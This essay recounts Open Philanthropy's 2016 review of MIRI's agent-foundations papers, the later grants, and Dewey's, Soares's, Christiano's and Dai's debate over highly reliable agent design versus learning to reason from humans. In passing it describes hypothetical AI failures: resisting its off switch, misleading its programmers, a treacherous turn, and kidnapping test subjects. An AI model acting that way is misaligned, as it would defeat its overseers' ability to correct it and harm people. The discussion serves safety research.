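In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had to decide how much money to give MIRI, which had not yet written up logical induction. Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to assess. Many of MIRI's problems fell outside any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge its papers. Open Philanthropy therefore set up a review of some of MIRI's best recent work. In September it published its conclusions and announced a $500,000 grant, made despite "strong reservations" about the research.

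### Papers and reviewers

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design. At Open Philanthropy's request, it gave preference to work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy was considering a larger grant that would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and wanted to see what new hires might produce. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have helped with.

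One of the five was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for reasoning about proofs. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, which MIRI could present only in person.

The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each paper except logical induction had reviews from two of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of them reviewed each paper except logical induction and Fallenstein and Kumar's, which had one outside reviewer because even one suitable reader was hard to find. That makes seven reviews from eight people, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the discrepancy. No outsider reviewed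 logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after seeing a presentation.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, he and the advisers met for a day with Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

In an email reprinted in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Beckstead explained that the outsiders would assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Only the advisers would judge how much such results might reduce the risk from AI.

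### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy made public five outside reviews and four by advisers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The most favourable is the outside review of Fallenstein and Kumar. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, because few people both know enough mathematical logic and can write proof software. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built a general-purpose proof system that could reason about programs that check proofs about other such programs, with the depth of nesting limited only by how many large cardinals one assumes. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program, and the software seemed to lack a checker that could run inside the logic and examine the proofs such a program would receive.

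The advisers who reviewed the same paper were less enthusiastic, mostly because of how they expected AI to work. One rated its promise for safety as "fairly typical" of the field. This adviser thought builders would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that their reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question". The other adviser rated the paper "less promising than usual", expecting AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only occasionally. If agents did turn out to be theorem provers, this adviser thought that adding axioms of trust one level at a time would be enough for any finite number of generations.

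Soares answered that a rule of thumb approximates something, and if the thing it approximates wouldn't work, the rule of thumb probably won't work well either. He did not want to build AI out of theorem provers. He hoped the work would push the program verification community towards tools for systems that change themselves, which he doubted the community would develop unprompted. He agreed with the first adviser that people most likely wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, but the two disagreed about how dangerous that was.

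*Inductive Coherence* describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps refining them. The program respects some logical relations before it has worked out which sentences are true, so two claims already identified as incompatible get probabilities that add up to at most 1. An outside reviewer saw no reason why a real decision maker should care about the particular properties in the paper. The program's running time is also doubly exponential, so *n* rounds of refinement take something like 2^(2^*n*) steps, and for ten rounds that number has 309 digits. Someone who had to stop after a few rounds could not tell how far the current probability was from its final value. The reviewer described MIRI's researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to having only skimmed their other papers. Soares replied that even a doubly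 exponential program was progress, because the existing ideals of induction could not be computed at all.

An adviser's objection to the same paper is more relevant to assurance. A program that overlooks some patterns can be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. But a program that satisfies inductive coherence may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The property therefore describes how capable the program eventually becomes and doesn't establish whether it is safe to act on its beliefs today.

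The adviser's example of better research was Double Q-learning. It improves on Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn how much reward each action will bring. Q-learning tends to overestimate rewards because it relies on the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 even though both actions are worth 0. Double Q-learning largely removes this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help. The agenda had left out program verification for the same reason.

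*Asymptotic Convergence* considers a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and learns each result after a delay that can grow without limit. The forecaster has a pool of prediction rules and wants to do about as well as the best of them. The results may come in ever larger batches, with a single coin toss deciding every result in a batch, and the forecaster sees none of a batch's results until it has predicted them all. After a large batch of heads, a forecaster who gives more weight to rules with better records will be very confident of heads, although the next coin is just as likely to land tails. The paper offers an algorithm that avoids this mistake and converges on the best possible predictions, provided the pool contains a rule that makes them.

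This paper got the worst reviews. One outsider thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. In one place, the proof applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a number that depended on chance. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor supplied clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper had not simply weighted the rules by their records. Soares replied that its authors had designed the batches to show how that method fails, so the reviewer seems to have missed an important point. But he agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

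An adviser thought this paper's result rested mostly on its assumption that a rule that predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Builders would need the same kind of assumption to trust a powerful AI because it behaved well in smaller-scale tests. The adviser accepted that better-understood methods are probably safer, and considered this "a relatively good reason" to study logical uncertainty, but disagreed with MIRI's strategy. In the adviser's view, MIRI worked very hard to give a system the right range of hypotheses about the world, whereas the adviser would assume that the range was wrong somewhere and make the system robust to such mistakes.

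### The two verdicts

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the notable exception and opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought MIRI's overall output was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This was a harsh comparison for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015. But the five items were only a sample of its work, and of the four advisers, only Christiano had reviewed logical induction.

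Open Philanthropy also concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might support. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought solutions would be useful and hard to reach. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively.

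Open Philanthropy was right to be less sure of this conclusion. A specialist can check a proof for gaps or judge how long a result would take to reproduce, but the usefulness of a theory of reasoning depends on what future AI is like and how well other safety methods turn out, and nobody was an expert on either in 2016. The advisers' low ratings mostly followed from their expectations about AI, so a reader with different expectations could accept everything they wrote about the mathematics and still value the agenda.

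### MIRI's forecasts and its reply

Before the reviews began, Soares had given Beckstead probabilities for how the outsiders would receive each paper. His middle category was "meh".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | How the reviews turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outsider was excited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outsiders were critical |
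| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outsider praised it highly |

He correctly predicted much of what reviewers would say, including that the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence* didn't look hard and that its purpose was unclear. But he gave the paper that reviewers liked best only a 10% chance of being well received, and he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found more than typographical errors in *Asymptotic Convergence*.

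In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares thought neither of the two weaker papers was compelling alone. He considered the mismatch between their methods more important, because it had prompted the work on logical induction. Reviewers who judged the papers one at a time could not easily see this. MIRI admitted that its exposition might have been at fault.

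Before the review, Yudkowsky had argued that difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. He expected progress in AI safety to come mainly from stating problems clearly enough that people could see they were open. His example was an AI that may have reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. Stuart Armstrong had proposed making the AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. Although the proposal "completely failed to work", Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress over joking about the danger. He thought the techniques that eventually went into a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. When MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, he took this as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the problem.

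MIRI had therefore warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the bad reviews are weak evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of valuable work of this kind and by 95% of worthless work. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that MIRI's work is valuable should lower it after one unimpressed review to

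0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

This defence is logically sound, but it makes MIRI's claims harder to test. If simple results can be deep and outsiders can't tell which ones are, they have to take MIRI's word or wait for other evidence. Soares seems to have recognised this. He wrote that choosing problems was largely a matter of mathematical intuitions, which were very difficult to explain to others, and that he hoped these intuitions would be easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to.

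### Who was qualified to judge?

The review's largest gap was that no outsider assessed logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until it could review a written version. Its verdict on progress therefore covers MIRI's work up to early 2016 and mostly leaves out logical induction, MIRI's best result.

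The sample also differed slightly from the one Soares had in mind. He had counted the two papers that led to logical induction as a single result, and his fifth choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which asks whether there is a large class of agents who each give some probability to what the other agents will actually do. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside reception, higher than he gave any paper the reviewers saw. Open Philanthropy did not send it out, possibly to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano had co-written an earlier paper in the same line of work.

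In a public discussion in 2017, one critic objected to the choice of advisers because all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. The critic added that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparably sceptical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. Another participant, who was critical of deep learning, replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had first pursued MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. This participant agreed, however, that the public account of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. The critic then named other people who knew MIRI's research, including Armstrong, Kosoy and Abram Demski.

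The objection has some merit, because the advisers' expectations about AI largely determined their ratings. But better reviewers would have been hard to find, since almost everyone who understood the agenda in depth had helped to develop it. Kosoy had written one of the papers under review and Demski had co-written another, so both would have been judging their own work. Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the alignment problem, and gave this as a reason to doubt its own assessment.

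### From $500,000 to several million

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI for one year. It thought one could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signalled its attitude. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about MIRI's agenda.

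Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money did not depend on the papers. Few other organisations worked on AI risk full-time, and MIRI's unusually pessimistic outlook added to the range of ideas in the field. MIRI had also written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and the advisers and grantmakers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from a second agenda, focused on machine learning, that MIRI had announced in May 2016, though only one MIRI staff member, a recent hire, had much experience in that area. Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

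Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it would probably stop within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several other large grants in the field. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought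 the case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" was much more robust.

With the invented numbers above, a single enthusiastic review would raise the probability that the work is valuable from 50% to 80%, because reviewers like valuable work four times as often as worthless work. But someone who asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If exactly one of ten independent reviewers were enthusiastic, the probability would be about 46%. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people it consulted. The 2017 reviewer was also judging a stronger result than the outsiders had seen in 2016, so the outsiders' opinions shouldn't count fully against that result.

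In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called the grant its largest contribution to date. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to go above half, so that an organisation would stay independent and other funders would share the cost.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, which includes some money it added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the pros and cons as similar to those in its earlier accounts. A committee that advised Open Philanthropy on grants to effective altruist organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Together with the 2017 grant, this came to about $2.6 million a year, well above the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.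 In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7,703,750. It also made a separate $150,000 grant for stipends to programmers and other technically skilled people considering a move into AI safety.

These five grants add up to about $14.8 million. The increase shows that Open Philanthropy came to take logical induction seriously and thought MIRI worth a substantial bet. It was not a reversal of the 2016 verdict on the agenda, since Open Philanthropy was still sceptical when it made the 2017 grant and reported no major change of view in 2019. A funder can rationally pay for research that it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough and few others will fund it. All the grants named here except the one for retraining were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on machine learning work or salaries as well as on theory.

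## Why did Daniel Dewey doubt that the agenda would yield usable assurance?

Open Philanthropy had called its 2016 view of the agenda tentative and said it hoped to write more. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, followed up in July 2017 with *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI's staff had commented on a first version. Many disagreed with its arguments or numbers, and some disagreed with one another. Dewey decided against a long revision and published the post as a snapshot of his beliefs. He warned that parts of it were very likely mistaken, though he didn't know which.

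### The case for the research

Dewey understood HRAD as an attempt to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making "in a complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". If it succeeded, researchers could combine the pieces into a full description of a machine that pursues a goal in the world, without accounting for how much computing power it would need. He thought the result might look like a modified AIXI. Ideally, researchers could also explain why no other description would do.

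As he understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe unless somebody made significant progress on many HRAD problems. He had often come away from conversations without a crisp statement of why. He and his colleagues tried to write down detailed arguments, but these didn't seem to capture MIRI's views and didn't persuade people at Open Philanthropy. He fell back on a simpler argument, in wording that he and Karnofsky had chosen:

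1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and many plausible systems will become so capable that nobody can intervene any more.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, so they should start by getting one.

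Dewey took this argument to be about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't involve decision theory, logical uncertainty or any particular way an AI might fail. He found it helpful to see HRAD as basic science, like the work of Faraday and Maxwell or of Turing, which began with a feeling that something lacked an explanation and uncovered truths that few could have predicted. Basic science can also support assurance by giving engineers a language for stating what a system will do in different circumstances and by helping them design better tests. But the argument shows only that designers need some basic science of AI. It takes a further premise to show that they need HRAD, and most of Dewey's doubts are about that premise.

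Soares replied in the comments that the summary was decent, but he rewrote its third step. In his version, designers can make many seemingly small mistakes early on that leave a system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to the decision in the early 1970s that the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length in front of it. The length therefore isn't known before the text is copied, and if the programmer forgets to check that the text fits, the copy can overwrite whatever lies beyond the space set aside for it. Attackers still exploit this mistake.

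The comparison is good evidence that an early choice can be easy to make and very hard to reverse. It is weaker evidence for the value of theory. Programmers already knew that they could store the length, so the designers of C mainly failed to foresee how people would use the language. People also discovered the problem through failures in use, and they survived those failures.

Soares also denied that he was asking for perfection. He expected any large piece of software to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he didn't think AGI code had to be bug-free or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. (In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky later called alignment lethally difficult but likewise said he was not talking about "provable" alignment.) Soares thought even a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. Failing that, it might make the system so obviously misaligned that its developers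 would know not to deploy it. If a careful team's project failed, he thought, it would probably be because the team never got AGI to work, or because it easily saw that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

Dewey found this particularly helpful, and it changes the argument. He had seen theory as protection against a hidden, fatal mistake, while in Soares's version it mostly keeps a team from getting stuck on a problem it can see. Presumably the danger is then that the team gives in to pressure and deploys anyway, or that a less careful team finishes first, though Soares didn't spell this out. His version makes experiments more valuable, because developers can learn from a failure they can see. Soares still thought that theory had to start early, because a team without it would have trouble improvising, late in development, a way to direct the system's reasoning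 at the right problems.

He also gave "unknown unknowns" less weight than Dewey did. MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind. A system might search out extreme solutions its designers never intended, optimise a quantity that matches their intentions only while the system is weak, or have reason to mislead its programmers. Soares had just explained that MIRI did not study logical uncertainty with a particular failure in mind, so Dewey was confused and asked which HRAD topics addressed which failures. Soares answered that the relationship is usually not so simple. For example, a basic understanding of how an agent compares its available actions would help people understand the first AGI systems in general, and so deal with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

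This explains why MIRI chose its topics, but it gives Dewey no way to check the choice. Each topic is supposed to help a little with everything, so a critic can't test one by asking whether solving it would prevent a particular failure. The critic has to wait until somebody uses the whole theory to build something.

### Where Dewey agreed

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He found Solomonoff's theory, AIXI and causal decision theory unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI should reason, in most and perhaps all of the ways MIRI did. He agreed that some advanced systems would pass a point after which nobody could intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be "very worried" unless they have a description of what an advanced system is doing that makes them confident it will be aligned.

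Dewey's standard of understanding was close to the formal one that Soares and Fallenstein had set in 2014. Like them, he thought that good behaviour in tests would not be enough without some explanation of how the system worked. But he doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would provide one.

He also gave weight to the disagreement of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI. He thought it would be wrong to give them only, say, a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

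### Would the theory apply to real machines?

Dewey's first reservation was that the earliest advanced AI systems probably wouldn't be understandable in HRAD's terms. He called HRAD a "complete axiomatic approach", meaning that it would end in a set of axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning and are chosen because they or their consequences are desirable. He gave roughly a 25% chance that such descriptions would apply to advanced AI.

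Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in it, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory were the closest existing work to HRAD, and neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought MIRI needed a much stronger recommendation than that. He acknowledged that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and said that attempts to apply such descriptions would be very informative and were the most likely thing to change his mind.

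In the comments, Dewey suggested trying HRAD on AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. AlphaGo has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long for it to finish, which makes it a case of logical uncertainty, and he thought HRAD could perhaps show how such a system might fail. This was a fair test that researchers could have run with existing machines, but nobody in the discussion offered a result.

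Soares accepted the observation about AIXI but not the conclusion. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as penalising complexity and searching through trees of possible moves. He offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whom he had discussed in *MIRI's Approach*, as better examples of useful basic theory. Researchers justify many machine learning methods by showing that they approximate Bayesian reasoning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. He wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about this or had misunderstood each other. Dewey replied that he was thinking more about it so that he could respond well, but he didn't answer further in the discussion.

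Kaj Sotala, who had challenged the diamond problem in 2015, offered another precedent, from software that runs several processes at once. If two processes each add $50 to an account that holds $100, both may read the balance before either updates it. Both then write $150, and one deposit is lost. If each process locks the data it is using, the two can end up waiting for each other forever. Engineers developed temporal logic to state exactly what such a system should do, for instance that a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. They can check a design against those statements before they write the program, although temporal logic doesn't help with the program's speed or appearance. Sotala suggested that HRAD might similarly produce a formal model for one part of an AI.

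Sotala gave Dewey the better answer, because in his example engineers do use a formal theory to prevent faults. Dewey called it an interesting comparison. But Sotala's example, like Soares's examples, supports a more modest goal than a complete description of a reasoner. The comparison is also limited because engineers can use temporal logic only when its statements can refer to the steps they write in their programs, and nobody writes the steps of a trained neural network.

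Dewey's other doubts were about that gap. From the literature and conversations with researchers, he gathered that relating the best current systems to a complete axiomatic description would be extremely difficult. Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning this way had generally learned less about their systems than they had from other theory and experiments. In principle, someone might show that a neural network trained to predict its next input is a particular approximation of Solomonoff's learner, but the two frameworks are so different that this might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

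An approximation of an ideal system might also lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. Nobody can run AIXI, so designers would have to replace it with a version that needs less computation. A faster version of logical induction that admits fewer traders, for example, would lose the guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit it. Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on how well ideal descriptions hold up when approximated.

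Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. He thought that if advanced AI arrived soon, it would probably resemble 2017 machine learning, and HRAD would be less likely to apply.

### Few advocates

Dewey's second reservation was that HRAD had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He took the unfavourable reviews of 2016 as some evidence, and called the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers probably the biggest single piece of evidence. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science of AI, even in an unfamiliar style.

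Dewey considered whether researchers simply disliked MIRI's manner or couldn't follow its writing, since MIRI was outside academia and its researchers explained their work very differently from most academics. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and some had been impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. He would have expected prejudiced reviews to be cruder and more uniformly dismissive. Researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was publishing on value specification and error tolerance, and Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

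Dewey himself supplied the best counterexample, MIRI's decision theory. He was pretty sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the lack of good objections. Yet it had won few advocates among professional philosophers, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He accepted that the same might be true of HRAD among AI researchers, but he knew of no comparable group of researchers who had studied HRAD closely and been convinced.

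This reservation was the easiest to overturn, since a few careful and enthusiastic readers would have weakened it. Within months one such reader appeared, a machine learning researcher whose praise of logical induction helped MIRI win its October 2017 grant. Dewey had lacked this kind of endorsement, though it came from only one person. A participant in the discussion also thought that the silence of AI researchers was uninformative, because most had never heard of MIRI's problems.

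### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey disagreed with MIRI mainly because he thought he knew of a better approach, which he called "learning to reason from humans". He based it heavily on Paul Christiano's writing but meant it to cover a wider range of methods.

Machine learning systems are usually trained to produce a result, such as a high score, and the way they reason is a by-product. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning directly. They would demonstrate how to reason about a problem, or approve and disapprove of the machine's own reasoning, and the machine would learn to reason in ways that match. If people could be confident that this had worked, he argued, they could be confident in the whole system, because it could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people would endorse. The agenda gives the example of a system that kidnaps test subjects in order to cure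 cancer. To do that, the system would have to reason from "this would speed up the trials" to "so take these people", and a system that reasons as people approve would not take that step. Nor would it search for bizarre solutions, unless people's own reasoning recommended such a search.

The machine could learn formal rules where people have them, as well as the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they aren't sure which theory is right. Dewey also wanted it to consult people more and take fewer risks when it was in an unfamiliar situation, was unsure whether people would approve, or was considering something that could do great harm.

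None of this seemed to him vastly harder than what machines could already learn. He would have been much more sceptical if the machine had to imitate human judgement perfectly, but Christiano had argued that it didn't. A system needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which the right one is "surrounded by a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". In his view, a system anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and this will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

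The crater matters most when one AI trains the next. In the comments, Christiano described a person who spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds, more than a million times faster. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its own successor, and so on, until the AIs reason much better than people but still in a way that people would endorse. One participant suspected that errors would compound along the chain.

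Whether they do depends on whether each generation corrects some of what it inherits. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the crater extend 10 units from the right answer, and let each generation halve the error it receives and add one unit of its own, so that

*e*(*n* + 1) = *e*(*n*)/2 + 1

A chain that starts with no error never gets more than 2 units away. In a second chain, where each generation adds its unit of error and corrects nothing, the eleventh generation is outside the crater. Yudkowsky essentially worried in 2008 that an AI's changes to itself might accumulate error like the second chain. Christiano argues that asking and not manipulating keep the error bounded, as in the first.

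Christiano wrote that a bad outcome would require designers to get their model of what people want badly wrong or, "more likely", to make an important mistake in the underlying framework. MIRI was worried about the framework. A system might have an adequate picture of what its user wants and still not be trying to do it, and then a wide margin for error in that picture does not help. Christiano's argument is therefore a good answer to the view that a machine must know human values exactly, but it does little to address Soares's concern about directing the machine's reasoning.

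In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a related reason for being more optimistic than MIRI. He thought there were several "saving throws", other things that could still go well after one had gone badly.

Dewey also thought that learning from people would cope better with unforeseen problems, because it doesn't require researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. If a lack of theory did expose people to many such problems, some would probably show up early, in systems too weak to do great harm, and researchers could then turn to HRAD. He made an exception for what Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, because that problem wouldn't show up in early systems.

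Dewey gave three reasons for not being more confident in his doubts. Building an aligned system much more powerful than a person might be significantly harder with learned rules of reasoning than with formally specified ones, and very little work had been done on the question. Some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for reliability. His arguments were also loose, so there could be problems he hadn't thought of.

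### Four credences

Dewey attached a rough probability to each stage of his argument, two of them with question marks.

| Credence | What it is a credence in | Assumed amount of other alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | HRAD's descriptions will apply to advanced AI systems | Not specified |
| 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers to build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible | Relatively little |
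| 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD | Not specified |
| 10% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, as in the 20% estimate | Reasonable amounts |

Multiplying the three percentages would be a mistake. The 20% already accounts for the 25%, because a theory can't help much if it doesn't apply, so multiplying them would count the doubt about applicability twice. If HRAD helps only when it applies, the two figures imply that it would help in 80% of the cases where it applies, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The 75% can't be a factor either, because it is a probability that favours HRAD's competitors.

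Dewey doesn't show how he got from 20% to 10%. One way to reconstruct the step is to read the 75% as the chance that other research will do HRAD's job for it. If that chance were the same whether or not HRAD would be helpful alone, HRAD would still be needed in a quarter of the cases, and the result would be

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

The 10% figure requires the chance that other research makes HRAD unnecessary to be only 50% in the cases where HRAD would help, and about 81% in the other cases (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.81 ≈ 75%). This is plausible because HRAD is most likely to be useful if advanced AI doesn't resemble today's machine learning, which is also when training on human reasoning is least sure to work.

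Dewey thought decisions should be based on the 10% figure, because other people were going to do other alignment research. He wrote that this figure made him "excited to support at least some HRAD work", since AI researchers and other funders were likely to neglect HRAD and MIRI could readily use more money. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers, and HRAD attracted few such people. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether its research was more important than it looked, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

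### Had enough people criticised the alternative?

Dai, whose remark about cryptography Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, questioned the comparison behind the 75%. He worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had examined it. MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Some people, including some at MIRI, had looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer any. If each critic found a different objection and thought it minor, nobody would notice how many there were. Dai still considered the approach one of the most promising available.

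Another participant asked whether the same point applied to Christiano, who had written far less than MIRI in his own defence. Dewey agreed. He said HRAD might be more mature as a body of work, but he saw a much smaller gap between the arguments that each approach was promising. He found Christiano's arguments "more solid", even though only Christiano was making them. He had found it much harder to understand any case for HRAD more detailed than the basic one.

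Dai replied that Christiano's arguments were easier to understand partly because nobody had yet forced him to complicate them. A system that learns from people is also supposed to keep up with AIs that don't. Dai asked how it could compete if its overseers disapproved of a powerful but dangerous technique and a rival whose owner didn't care about safety used it. HRAD, he argued, might at least persuade mainstream researchers to give up opaque designs. Dai also pointed out that Christiano had revised a post from March 2016 to say that other problems now looked more serious than the one it discussed. Dai took this to mean that Christiano now thought his approach was harder, and believed Dewey should adjust his estimate accordingly.

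Christiano agreed with Dai's basic point about scrutiny, but he thought his own approach was much easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing code and pseudocode that people could examine. He thought its greater concreteness might more than make up for its having had less discussion. He said he would prefer his systems to keep up with unaligned ones, but that his approach didn't strictly require it. He thought people should compare how hard it would be to reach the same goal by each route.

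That rule is fair for comparing the two approaches, but it doesn't help a developer compete with a reckless rival. Another participant thought both approaches were very unlikely to produce safe systems that perform as well as unsafe ones, and concluded that developers of safe systems would have to stay ahead.

Christiano's more important claim was that MIRI would run into many of his problems too. Solomonoff's learner and logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. There is a proven limit on how many mistakes Solomonoff's learner makes, but not on when it makes them, so one could come at the worst possible moment. A neural network that performs well in training and then fails on an unusual input is unreliable in the same way. Christiano suggested that researchers might learn to look inside the learner's hypotheses or to exclude the kinds that fail catastrophically.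 They might also train the system on inputs chosen to make it fail, or let it act only when several models agree. He expected these remedies to be useful for both approaches. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the shared difficulties and spend less effort on decision theory or logical uncertainty.

Dai drew the opposite lesson about Solomonoff's learner. He thought that if the ideal is unreliable, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one. He compared this to replacing causal decision theory when it gives bad answers, rather than adding an exception for each one. This is a sensible aim, but nobody had a better ideal. Until someone finds one, Christiano's point holds, and a designer who follows HRAD can't claim more reliable learning than one who trains a network.

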